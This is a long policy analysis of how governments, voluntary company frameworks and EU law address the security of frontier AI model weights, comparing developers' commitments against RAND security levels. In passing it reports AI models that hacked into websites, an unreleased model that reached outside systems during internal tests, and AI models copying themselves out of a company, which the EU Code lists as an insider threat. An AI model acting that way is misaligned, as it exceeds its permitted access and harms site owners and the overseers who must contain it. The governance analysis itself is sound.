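In September 2024 the bureau published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the questions routine. The rule would have applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. Such companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of activities planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them detailed questions, giving them 30 days to reply and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. A company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The bureau thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, a small burden for companies of this size.

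The draft rule covered some of the six questions well. It would have identified who held the weights, and quarterly reports would have revealed changes. But its list of topics left out which attackers a company expected to stop, which gaps it knew about and when it would close them. The bureau could have asked about these anyway, because the list was only a minimum. A list of measures is hard to judge without a benchmark. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested that the protections covered by the reporting duty could become stricter and more codified over time, and gave RAND's levels as an example. He also wrote that no company then met SL3, a claim outsiders had little means of checking.

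The reporting duty ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. AGORA's policy database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists the order as defunct. The bureau had not issued its final rule by then, and the revocation removed the instruction to write one. The power to demand answers came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports from industry in support of national defence. A later president could therefore ask similar questions without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force.

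On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration returned to the subject, this time relying on cooperation, with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In April, Anthropic had alarmed officials by limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under the order, agencies design a classified process for measuring models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers may submit these models for review for up to 30 days before release, but they may also decline, because the order rules out using the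 framework to create a mandatory licence.

Developers now have security questions for governments too. Nixon Peabody's *Executive Order on AI and Security* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the framework must provide for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and that the government will choose private "trusted partners" to receive early access. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), also a law firm analysis, lists what the order left unsettled, including which materials developers would share, how agencies would handle trade secrets and model weights, and who would receive them. If an agency or partner gets a copy of the weights, there is one more place to steal them from. The developer then has good reason to ask the agency the same six questions, and an agency that cannot answer them should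 probably test the model on the developer's own servers.

Congress has asked about AI security in hearings, where answers are public and tend to be general. Two days after the order, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His written testimony recommended layered defences, access controls and penetration testing, but did not give any member's security level. An industry body can hardly disclose one member's weaknesses in front of its competitors. A committee that wants answers to the six questions would have to ask each company and hear part of the reply in private.

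Governments have also begun to discuss which models they should ask developers about. In August 2026, the ministers responsible for domestic security in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand met in Sydney. According to the official communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they "discussed" which characteristics of an AI model may require additional government scrutiny. They also committed to working more closely with industry, including on timely access to frontier models, and shared lessons from national exercises. The communiqué doesn't mention model weights or security levels, so it gives developers no specific expectation to meet. An agreed list of characteristics would still help officials decide which models the second of the six questions should cover.

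The most forceful recent questions came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, after the companies' models had hacked into websites in several incidents. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials. With the safety documents and the marketing materials, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. The same comparison would work for a company that advertised SL3 while its own records described an unguarded copy of the weights. But the reported demands concern possible harm to consumers,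 not how well a company could resist a spy. Investigators would also have much less to compare if a company had never advertised a security level.

### Evasive answers and sensitive ones

A developer can evade a precise question by answering a slightly different one. If an official asks about a model and the company replies about its training environment, the reply may be accurate but leave out the partner's copy. Written questions with a separate space for each of the five environments make such omissions visible. Repeating the questions every quarter also helps, because a company can't easily present a gap as temporary when it appears in three reports in a row. Neither technique works if a company declines to answer, as it may under a voluntary arrangement, but an official can still record the refusal and ask why other developers were able to answer.

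Some evasiveness is reasonable because honest answers would help thieves. An attacker who read Arden's replies would know to try the partner first and then the repaired layer. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. A file describing the weak points of every leading developer would attract the most capable intelligence services, so the agency that keeps it may need better security than the developers themselves.

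One response is to publish some answers and keep others confidential. The level, the model and the target date would help an attacker fairly little, so a company could publish them. The evidence and the known gaps are more dangerous to disclose, so an official might hear them in a classified briefing and keep no written copy of the most sensitive details. It is harder to decide whether to publish that a particular partner is only at SL2. Doing so would pressure the developer to fix the problem, but would also show attackers the easiest target until it did.

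How frankly developers answer depends partly on whether the law keeps their answers confidential. Under the Defense Production Act, the government may not publish what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. It is less clear how far information that companies volunteer is protected. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on how agencies will treat it and when the public could obtain it. Without that guidance, cautious lawyers will probably advise developers to answer vaguely.

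Governments could also use classified channels to send information to developers. State attacks seldom become public, so a company that relies on public reports will tend to underestimate state attackers. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to share threat information with industry at suitable classification levels. A separate RAND study outlines a model in which companies regulate themselves while the government contributes security standards, intelligence and technical expertise. A developer has more reason to describe its weaknesses if it learns something useful in return. However, voters and outside researchers cannot judge answers given in secret.

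Developers also need to know whom to answer. In the United States, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the FTC have each done some of the questioning since 2023. Rosen and Covino propose that the intelligence office gather classified threat information and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body for testing AI, handle risk reports from industry. The NSA would offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats. A named contact in each agency would spare companies from repeating sensitive details to people who don't need them, and would make it harder for companies to give two agencies different accounts.

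Companies will probably speak more freely to CAISI, which cannot punish them, than to the FTC, which may be building a case. But CAISI cannot require them to answer. A government could separate the two roles, with one agency that advises in confidence and another that investigates when something has gone wrong. Companies would then want to know when the advisory agency may pass information to the investigating one, and it would be better to write that rule before the first briefing than after an incident.

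Finally, governments need people who can understand the replies. An official with no security background might read Arden's answer about the September test as good news because the attackers never reached the weights. Rosen and Covino say that CAISI holds most of the federal government's expertise on frontier AI but lacks the resources its mission requires. They recommend giving it at least $84 million a year. They also propose a reserve of vetted experts with security clearances whom the government could call on in an emergency. These experts could help judge developers' answers outside emergencies, although many of the best candidates will have worked for those developers.

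Experts will not settle every dispute, and they disagree most about SL4 and SL5. An official who asks a company about those levels should therefore also ask for its reasoning and show it to more than one expert.

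## Security levels in voluntary company commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to employees who needed them for their work, to store the weights in a suitably secure environment, and to watch for insider threats as carefully as they did for their most valuable trade secrets. RAND had not yet published its security levels, so the only benchmark was how well each company protected its other property, regardless of how much a theft might harm outsiders.

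At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The companies repeated the promise to protect unreleased model weights and agreed to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. A company that could not keep a model's risks below that level was not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments did not specify a security level, and they let each company choose its own risk limit.

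METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

RAND did not say which models need which level of security. Companies decide this themselves in their safety frameworks. A company describes a dangerous ability that its models do not yet have, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. It also names the protection it will apply to a model with that ability, such as security against criminal groups. The company tests its models as it develops them. When a model has the ability, or comes so close that the company cannot rule it out, the company puts the protection in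 place and announces it.

This arrangement lets a company avoid paying for heavy security on models that do not need it. It also makes the company choose its safeguards before it knows how inconvenient they will be. However, the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, and thresholds often depend on words such as "significantly" that people can interpret differently.

Timing is another difficulty, because a company can train a better model in months but may need years to rebuild its network or get special hardware. If the model is ready before the security upgrades, the company has to pause, break its security commitment or rewrite it.

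Some models may never trigger a threshold because nobody tests them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, gives examples such as versions without safety training that researchers use in experiments and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. A small team may use such a model without the company running a full evaluation. Yet a thief might prefer it to the public version because it has fewer safeguards to remove. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of all their internal models and apply stronger security to the riskier ones.

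### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASLs cover misuse by customers as well as theft, unlike RAND's similarly numbered levels. Until May 2025 all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, which included defences against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights.

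The next level, ASL-3, depended mainly on a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3. But the model had improved on some of the relevant tests, so Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for its successor.

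Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the successor, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it activated ASL-3 because it could not rule this out and wanted to practise using the protections before it definitely needed them. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

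The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this threshold was unlikely to add much to what such attackers can already do.

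This is an outcome claim. The policy had been more prescriptive until October 2024, when Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with general standards so that it could adapt more easily. It still described more than 100 new controls in May 2025, and drew attention to four:

- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights
- approval by a second person, for a limited time, whenever an employee needs access to the weights
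- software on staff computers that blocks any program not on an approved list
- stricter review of changes to sensitive code

Anthropic called the data limits preliminary and gave no figure for them, so outsiders could not tell how much the limits would slow a theft. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". Its standard anticipated 5 to 10 percent, and RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least 5 percent in a company of this size. The share might have been lower if Anthropic had counted only its security specialists.

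The evidence came mostly from Anthropic. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and the company held several general security certifications. But it did not publish the auditors' findings, and its list of remaining work included reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Outsiders could learn which kinds of defences existed, but not how often staff could get around them.

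#### Who counts as an insider

On 14 May 2025, shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as employees who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers other employees, who would first have to gain access to those systems.

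RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who start with access to sensitive resources, so Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment is weaker against them. Anthropic's practice may be stronger than its commitment, since approval by a second person also restrains staff who have access.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasoning. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The argument about likelihood is reasonable, but a leak would be harder to repair, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone permanent access, while Anthropic can block a jailbreak once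 it finds one. The timing also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had corrected its threat model or avoided missing its own standard.

Cloud hosting led to another dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post from November 2025, argued that model weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post argued that this includes teams at its own hosting companies, which Anthropic was unlikely to stop. Anthropic does require its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review and protection against insiders. The disagreement depends partly on whether a cloud company's employees count as outsiders, whom ASL-3 covers, or as insiders with access, whom it excludes.

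### Six frameworks compared

The table covers six large developers. The Anthropic entry describes the version that took effect in July 2026, and the others describe the versions METR compared in December 2025. "High" and "Critical" are the companies' own labels for the more dangerous classes of model.

| Company | RAND levels | Protection at each threshold | Who decides | Revisions and reservations |
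|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | cites SL4 | its ASL-3 protections for models that help novices make known chemical or biological weapons; roughly SL4, as advice to the whole industry, for models that can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and an oversight trust | excluded more insiders in 2025; made its strongest safeguards depend on rivals in 2026; added regular risk reports |
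| Google DeepMind | cites SL2 to SL4 | SL2 for weapons, hacking and manipulation; SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research; SL4 for models that can replace any AI research team | an "appropriate governance function" | added manipulation in 2025; SL4 is for the whole field to take on |
| OpenAI | none | six groups of security practices at High; further safeguards at Critical, not yet specified | company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model |
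| Meta | none | access for a core research team at High, and for a small number of experts at Critical | a leadership team | at Critical, protects only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
| Microsoft | none by number | at High, protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats"; the strongest safeguards at Critical | executive officers or their delegates | says that security for Critical models needs more work |
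| xAI | none | protection against "a motivated non-state actor", whatever the model | unclear | uses numerical thresholds for releasing models, but not for security |

The companies disagree on how much security a given danger requires. For a model that helps people of modest skill make known weapons, Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2, while Microsoft calls for protection against criminals and insiders, which is close to RAND's definition of SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 is somewhere between the two, at least in its protection against insiders. If all three trained equally dangerous models and did exactly what they promised, Google DeepMind's would be the easiest to steal, although Google's actual security may well be stronger than the minimum it recommends.

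Levels with the same number can also mean different things. Security Level 2 at G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, is meant to make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups. RAND's SL2 is meant to stop lone professionals with a budget of $10,000. An official who compared the numbers without reading the definitions would rank the levels incorrectly.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two companies in the table that cite SL4, both treat it as a goal for the industry, and neither has promised to reach it alone. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic recommends it at a similar threshold and also for models that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists.

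### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic now promises less than it did in 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company would have had to pause if it reached a threshold before its protections were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

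Its argument is that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. This argument has some force for weight security. If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches SL4, a foreign intelligence service can steal from the other two, so the public gains little from the first company's effort. The argument is much weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because its weights are the ones a state most wants and a rival's weights are no substitute.

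Anthropic accepts this exception. It will delay development if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. The delay will last until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have effective safeguards and it is behind them. Companies rarely know that much about one another, so Anthropic will often be unable to tell whether either condition applies. It acknowledges this and says it will have to use its judgement.

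Critics object that the new policy leaves too much to that judgement. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 review, argues that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. Anthropic did add some checks. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees see the full text. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

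Anthropic now publishes its security plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as goals rather than commitments. As of October 2026, the company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The same document says that models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such models, so models may reach that threshold before the company has finished hardening its systems.

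The roadmap also shows how deadlines get postponed. In spring 2026 Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a study of isolated networks by 15 May. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of old targets, records that the company moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, but without matching physical security, and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Readers can follow these changes only because Anthropic keeps the old versions online, which few such commitments require.

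OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In the second version, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

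The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a set of security practices for models at the High threshold, but it also left the response to the higher Critical threshold unspecified, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI expected to specify one before any model got that far. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. By then, an unreleased model had already reached outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The threshold prompted OpenAI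 to act, but the company was still working out what to do. Anthropic had handled this better in 2025, when it built protections before it was sure it needed them.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

METR compares passages from the twelve frameworks and records which of nine common elements each framework contains. The elements include security, thresholds, and conditions for halting work. Nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. METR does not grade the passages, so Meta's "commercially practicable" security and Google DeepMind's SL3 both count as weight security.

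In the 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, graded the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and company governance. They published a quotation and a reason for each score.

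Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion, was 54 percent. Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another. The gap between the ceiling and the median was largest in governance, at 75 percent against 20 percent. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

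The scores measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their actual security. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The criteria are debatable too, since one of the researchers helped write the risk management framework behind them. However the criteria are weighted, most policies leave vital decisions open. They use phrases such as "may consider" at important points, and often do not make clear who has the final say. The researchers conclude that the companies' frameworks currently help companies improve their own practice more than they help outsiders hold companies to account.

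Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its commitments. The new version would probably gain marks for its risk reports and lose some for replacing firm requirements with recommendations, so the old score is a poor guide to how Anthropic compares with the other companies now.

### What the companies actually achieve

No leading developer has published an independent assessment of its RAND level, so outsiders rely on informed guesses. Belfield thought in 2024 that no company met SL3. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 work and that others were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies, but stressed that this was her own estimate and that the information was not public.

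*Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3 in 2026, with a few measures closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's list of approved software. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are also a step toward SL4, but they work through the network, whereas SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware.

The three estimates suggest progress of about one level in two years, but they come from different people who did not publish a method, so part of the apparent progress may only reflect different judgements. None distinguishes between the measures a company has installed and the attackers it could stop. Even if the latest estimate is right, SL3 is not meant to stop a determined state, and according to the same essay, models such as Claude Mythos Preview already have hacking abilities that a state would want.

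In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its restricted release of that model, an unauthorised group reportedly reached it through access the company had given to a contractor. The essay describes this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at the company that spring. In March, a badly configured website system had revealed information about the model early, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

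The reports describe people using Mythos Preview, not copying its weights. The incident therefore does not prove that Anthropic had failed to meet ASL-3 security or that its security was below SL3, since both concern theft. But Anthropic had decided to limit the model to a few people, and a contractor's access was enough to get around that limit on the first day. The ASL-3 report had listed partners' security among its criteria, and contractors are also a weak point for theft if their accounts can reach the weights.

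Another lapse concerned the half of ASL-3 that deals with misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that monitor conversations, to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not cover a set of contractor conversations from May 2025, the month Anthropic announced ASL-3, until April 2026. The public learned of the gap in August 2026 because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report. The disclosure shows that the reports are useful, but it also means that nobody outside the company could have noticed the gap.

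### What holds a company to its word

No regulator enforces a voluntary commitment, and the company that made it can usually change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect, but outsiders have no right to object.

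Concern for their reputation gives companies some reason to keep their commitments. The SaferAI researchers cite evidence that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Employees can be the hardest to satisfy because they know whether the policy matches daily practice. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of its policy and says it will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the firm does not assess whether the security was good enough.

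Public embarrassment is most effective at holding companies to voluntary commitments when outsiders can tell that a promise has been broken. Vague wording makes this difficult, and so do revisions, because a company that misses a target can replace it with an easier one. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. A public log of changes helps readers judge whether a company revised a commitment because it learned something or because keeping it was inconvenient.

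Customers can demand more from AI developers than the public can. A bank or hospital that buys an AI service can ask for security certificates, write standards into the contract and choose another provider if the answers are poor. But customers care mainly about their own data and whether the service works. The theft of a model's weights might do them little direct harm, so they have little reason to pay for SL4.

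Laws against deceptive business practices can turn a voluntary statement into a legal risk. In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to them. In 2020, the video service Zoom settled FTC allegations that it had advertised end-to-end encryption without providing it. A false claim to be at SL3 could lead to a similar case. A commitment that is not addressed to customers, or that describes only an intention, would be harder to challenge. Some frameworks now have firmer legal backing, and OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union.

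Deception law punishes false statements rather than weak security, so a company can avoid the risk of a deception claim by saying less about its security, unless another law requires it to disclose specific information.

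## Security duties in European and US state law

Since January 2026, large frontier developers in California have had to publish how they protect their unreleased model weights. New York will require something similar from January 2027. The European Union goes further and requires developers to protect the weights. Both kinds of duty produce a written framework with a section on weights, but a company that accurately describes poor security meets a duty to disclose while breaking a duty to be secure.

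### What Article 55 requires

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) that pose "systemic risk". This is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

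Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer based outside the EU has the same duties if it puts the model on the EU market. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model under an open licence does not automatically remove these duties.

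The word "adequate" is vague. Recital 115, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the Act, mentions theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. But it doesn't specify how capable an attacker the developer must withstand, so a company could take "adequate" to mean anything from protection against amateurs to protection against the world's best intelligence services.

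### The security goal in the Code of Practice

The Act provides for a voluntary code of practice to fill such gaps. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The sixth, on security, requires companies that sign to write a "Security Goal" stating which attackers their protections are meant to stop, and to install protections that meet it.

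Each signatory's security goal must cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The glossary defines the external threats as groups comparable to about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Apart from the currency, this is RAND's description of an OC3 syndicate. The definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies, AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company, and accidental leaks.

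The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so every signatory must aim to defend against roughly the attackers that define SL3, even though the commitment doesn't mention a security level.

RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but the Code doesn't say how often protections should succeed. A signatory must instead reduce the risk from theft to an "acceptable" level, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. Two companies with the same security goals could therefore accept quite different chances of failure.

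An appendix lists 25 objectives in five groups, with at least one measure for achieving each objective. The table compares some of these measures with RAND's SL3 benchmark on the same subject.

| Group in the Code | Example from the Code | RAND's SL3 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| General security | regular software updates | critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems |
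| Stored weights | a registry of every device and location that holds the weights | prevention of stray copies, or regular searches for them |
| Access to weights in use | a limit on the number of people with less restricted access | at most 50 people working directly with the weights |
| Insider threats | background checks; isolated environments for running models | a full insider threat programme |
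| Assurance | frequent simulated attacks, "as appropriate" | simulated attacks by an elite outside team with the company's code and an employee's login |

The Code sets few numerical requirements. It calls for encryption of at least 256-bit strength and a check of access rights at least every six months, both of which an assessor could verify quickly. A limit on the number of people with access is much harder to judge. A company that reduced access from 600 people to 500 would have limited the number, but it would still have to explain how giving 500 people access is compatible with preventing insider threats.

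Companies may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the replacement to the regulator. This is an equivalence claim, but a stricter one than RAND's, because the company has to match each substitute to a stated objective. The substitutes could still share a weak point, but companies must also meet the Security Goal as a whole, which should expose the problem if someone checks compliance.

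#### When the commitment applies

The security commitment covers a model until the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. AISI's July 2026 comparison put open-weight models only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If open-weight models catch up as quickly in other abilities, a developer's model could drop out of the commitment within a year of release. Article 55 contains no such exemption.

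#### Assessment and reporting

The company does much of the assessment itself. It must arrange simulated attacks, pay outsiders who find flaws, and test the integrity of its staff. It needs regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and in practice the company decides whether it is. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, it must assess whether its safety framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

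The results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Before a model goes on sale, the developer writes a Model Report that includes the Security Goal, the protections, and an explanation of how they meet the goal. The developer must also explain how far the protections match international standards or other guidance, and Samwald and colleagues give the RAND report as an example. A company can therefore still use SL3 as evidence. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

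If someone steals the weights, or the company has good reason to suspect it, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to the weights as well as copying, and the company has to report it even if nobody was hurt.

### How SL3 left the text

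Earlier drafts named RAND's levels. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) would have committed companies to protect unreleased weights "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". Independent experts wrote the draft. They said they had specified a level they thought appropriate because respondents had asked for more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on the choice.

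In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". Three months earlier, the wording had referred to RAND's benchmark instead of its goal, so the requirement had shifted from security measures to a security outcome. The final version, in July, described an attacker to defend against and listed measures that companies could replace with alternatives.

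| Version | Minimum protection | Attackers beyond the minimum | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | RAND's SL3 benchmark | encouraged SL4 or above for companies that expect states to attack | covered |
| Third draft, March 2025 | RAND's SL3 goal "or equivalent" | higher goals, with SL4 and SL5 as examples | covered, along with training data and code |
| Final Code, July 2025 | criminal groups of about OC3 strength, and insiders | "other expected threat actors" | no specific measures |

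METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* illustrates what the March version, the third draft, could have meant for a company. It is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on that draft. It calls for SL3 before the company develops a model that could guide non-experts to weapons capable of killing more than 100 people, and for work on SL4 once the company can foresee attackers of OC4 strength. For models that could automate much of AI research, it requires at least SL4, but states that the necessary measures "have not yet been developed".

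The final wording has the advantage of describing the attacker in the Code's own terms, which don't depend on what RAND does next. A Code that required "RAND SL3" would now refer to a scale that RAND has renamed and to software update deadlines that the British government considers too slow. The description is also a more direct standard than a list of security measures, because a company that has installed every measure must still explain why a criminal group would fail.

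The main loss is a shared scale that officials can use to compare companies. "SL3" refers to a public document with definitions, measures and a record of expert disagreement, while "other expected threat actors" could mean almost anyone. The final Code also no longer encourages companies to prepare for SL4, and it dropped the second draft's frequent reviews by an accredited third party.

The Code's omission of research ideas is harder to assess. Recital 115 mentions algorithms, so a developer that fully followed the Code's measures might still fall short of Article 55. However, nobody had published a scale for protecting research ideas in 2025.

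Overall, the minimum changed little, since every version includes criminal groups and insiders. The final text is vaguer about nation-state attackers, who are the most expensive to protect against and the ones experts agree on least.

### Presumption of conformity

A company that signs and follows the Code is not fully protected from punishment, because of a principle of European product law called presumption of conformity.

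For many products, EU law sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes these as operational rules written by European standards bodies. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why the product falls short. The manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then it must prove compliance by other means.

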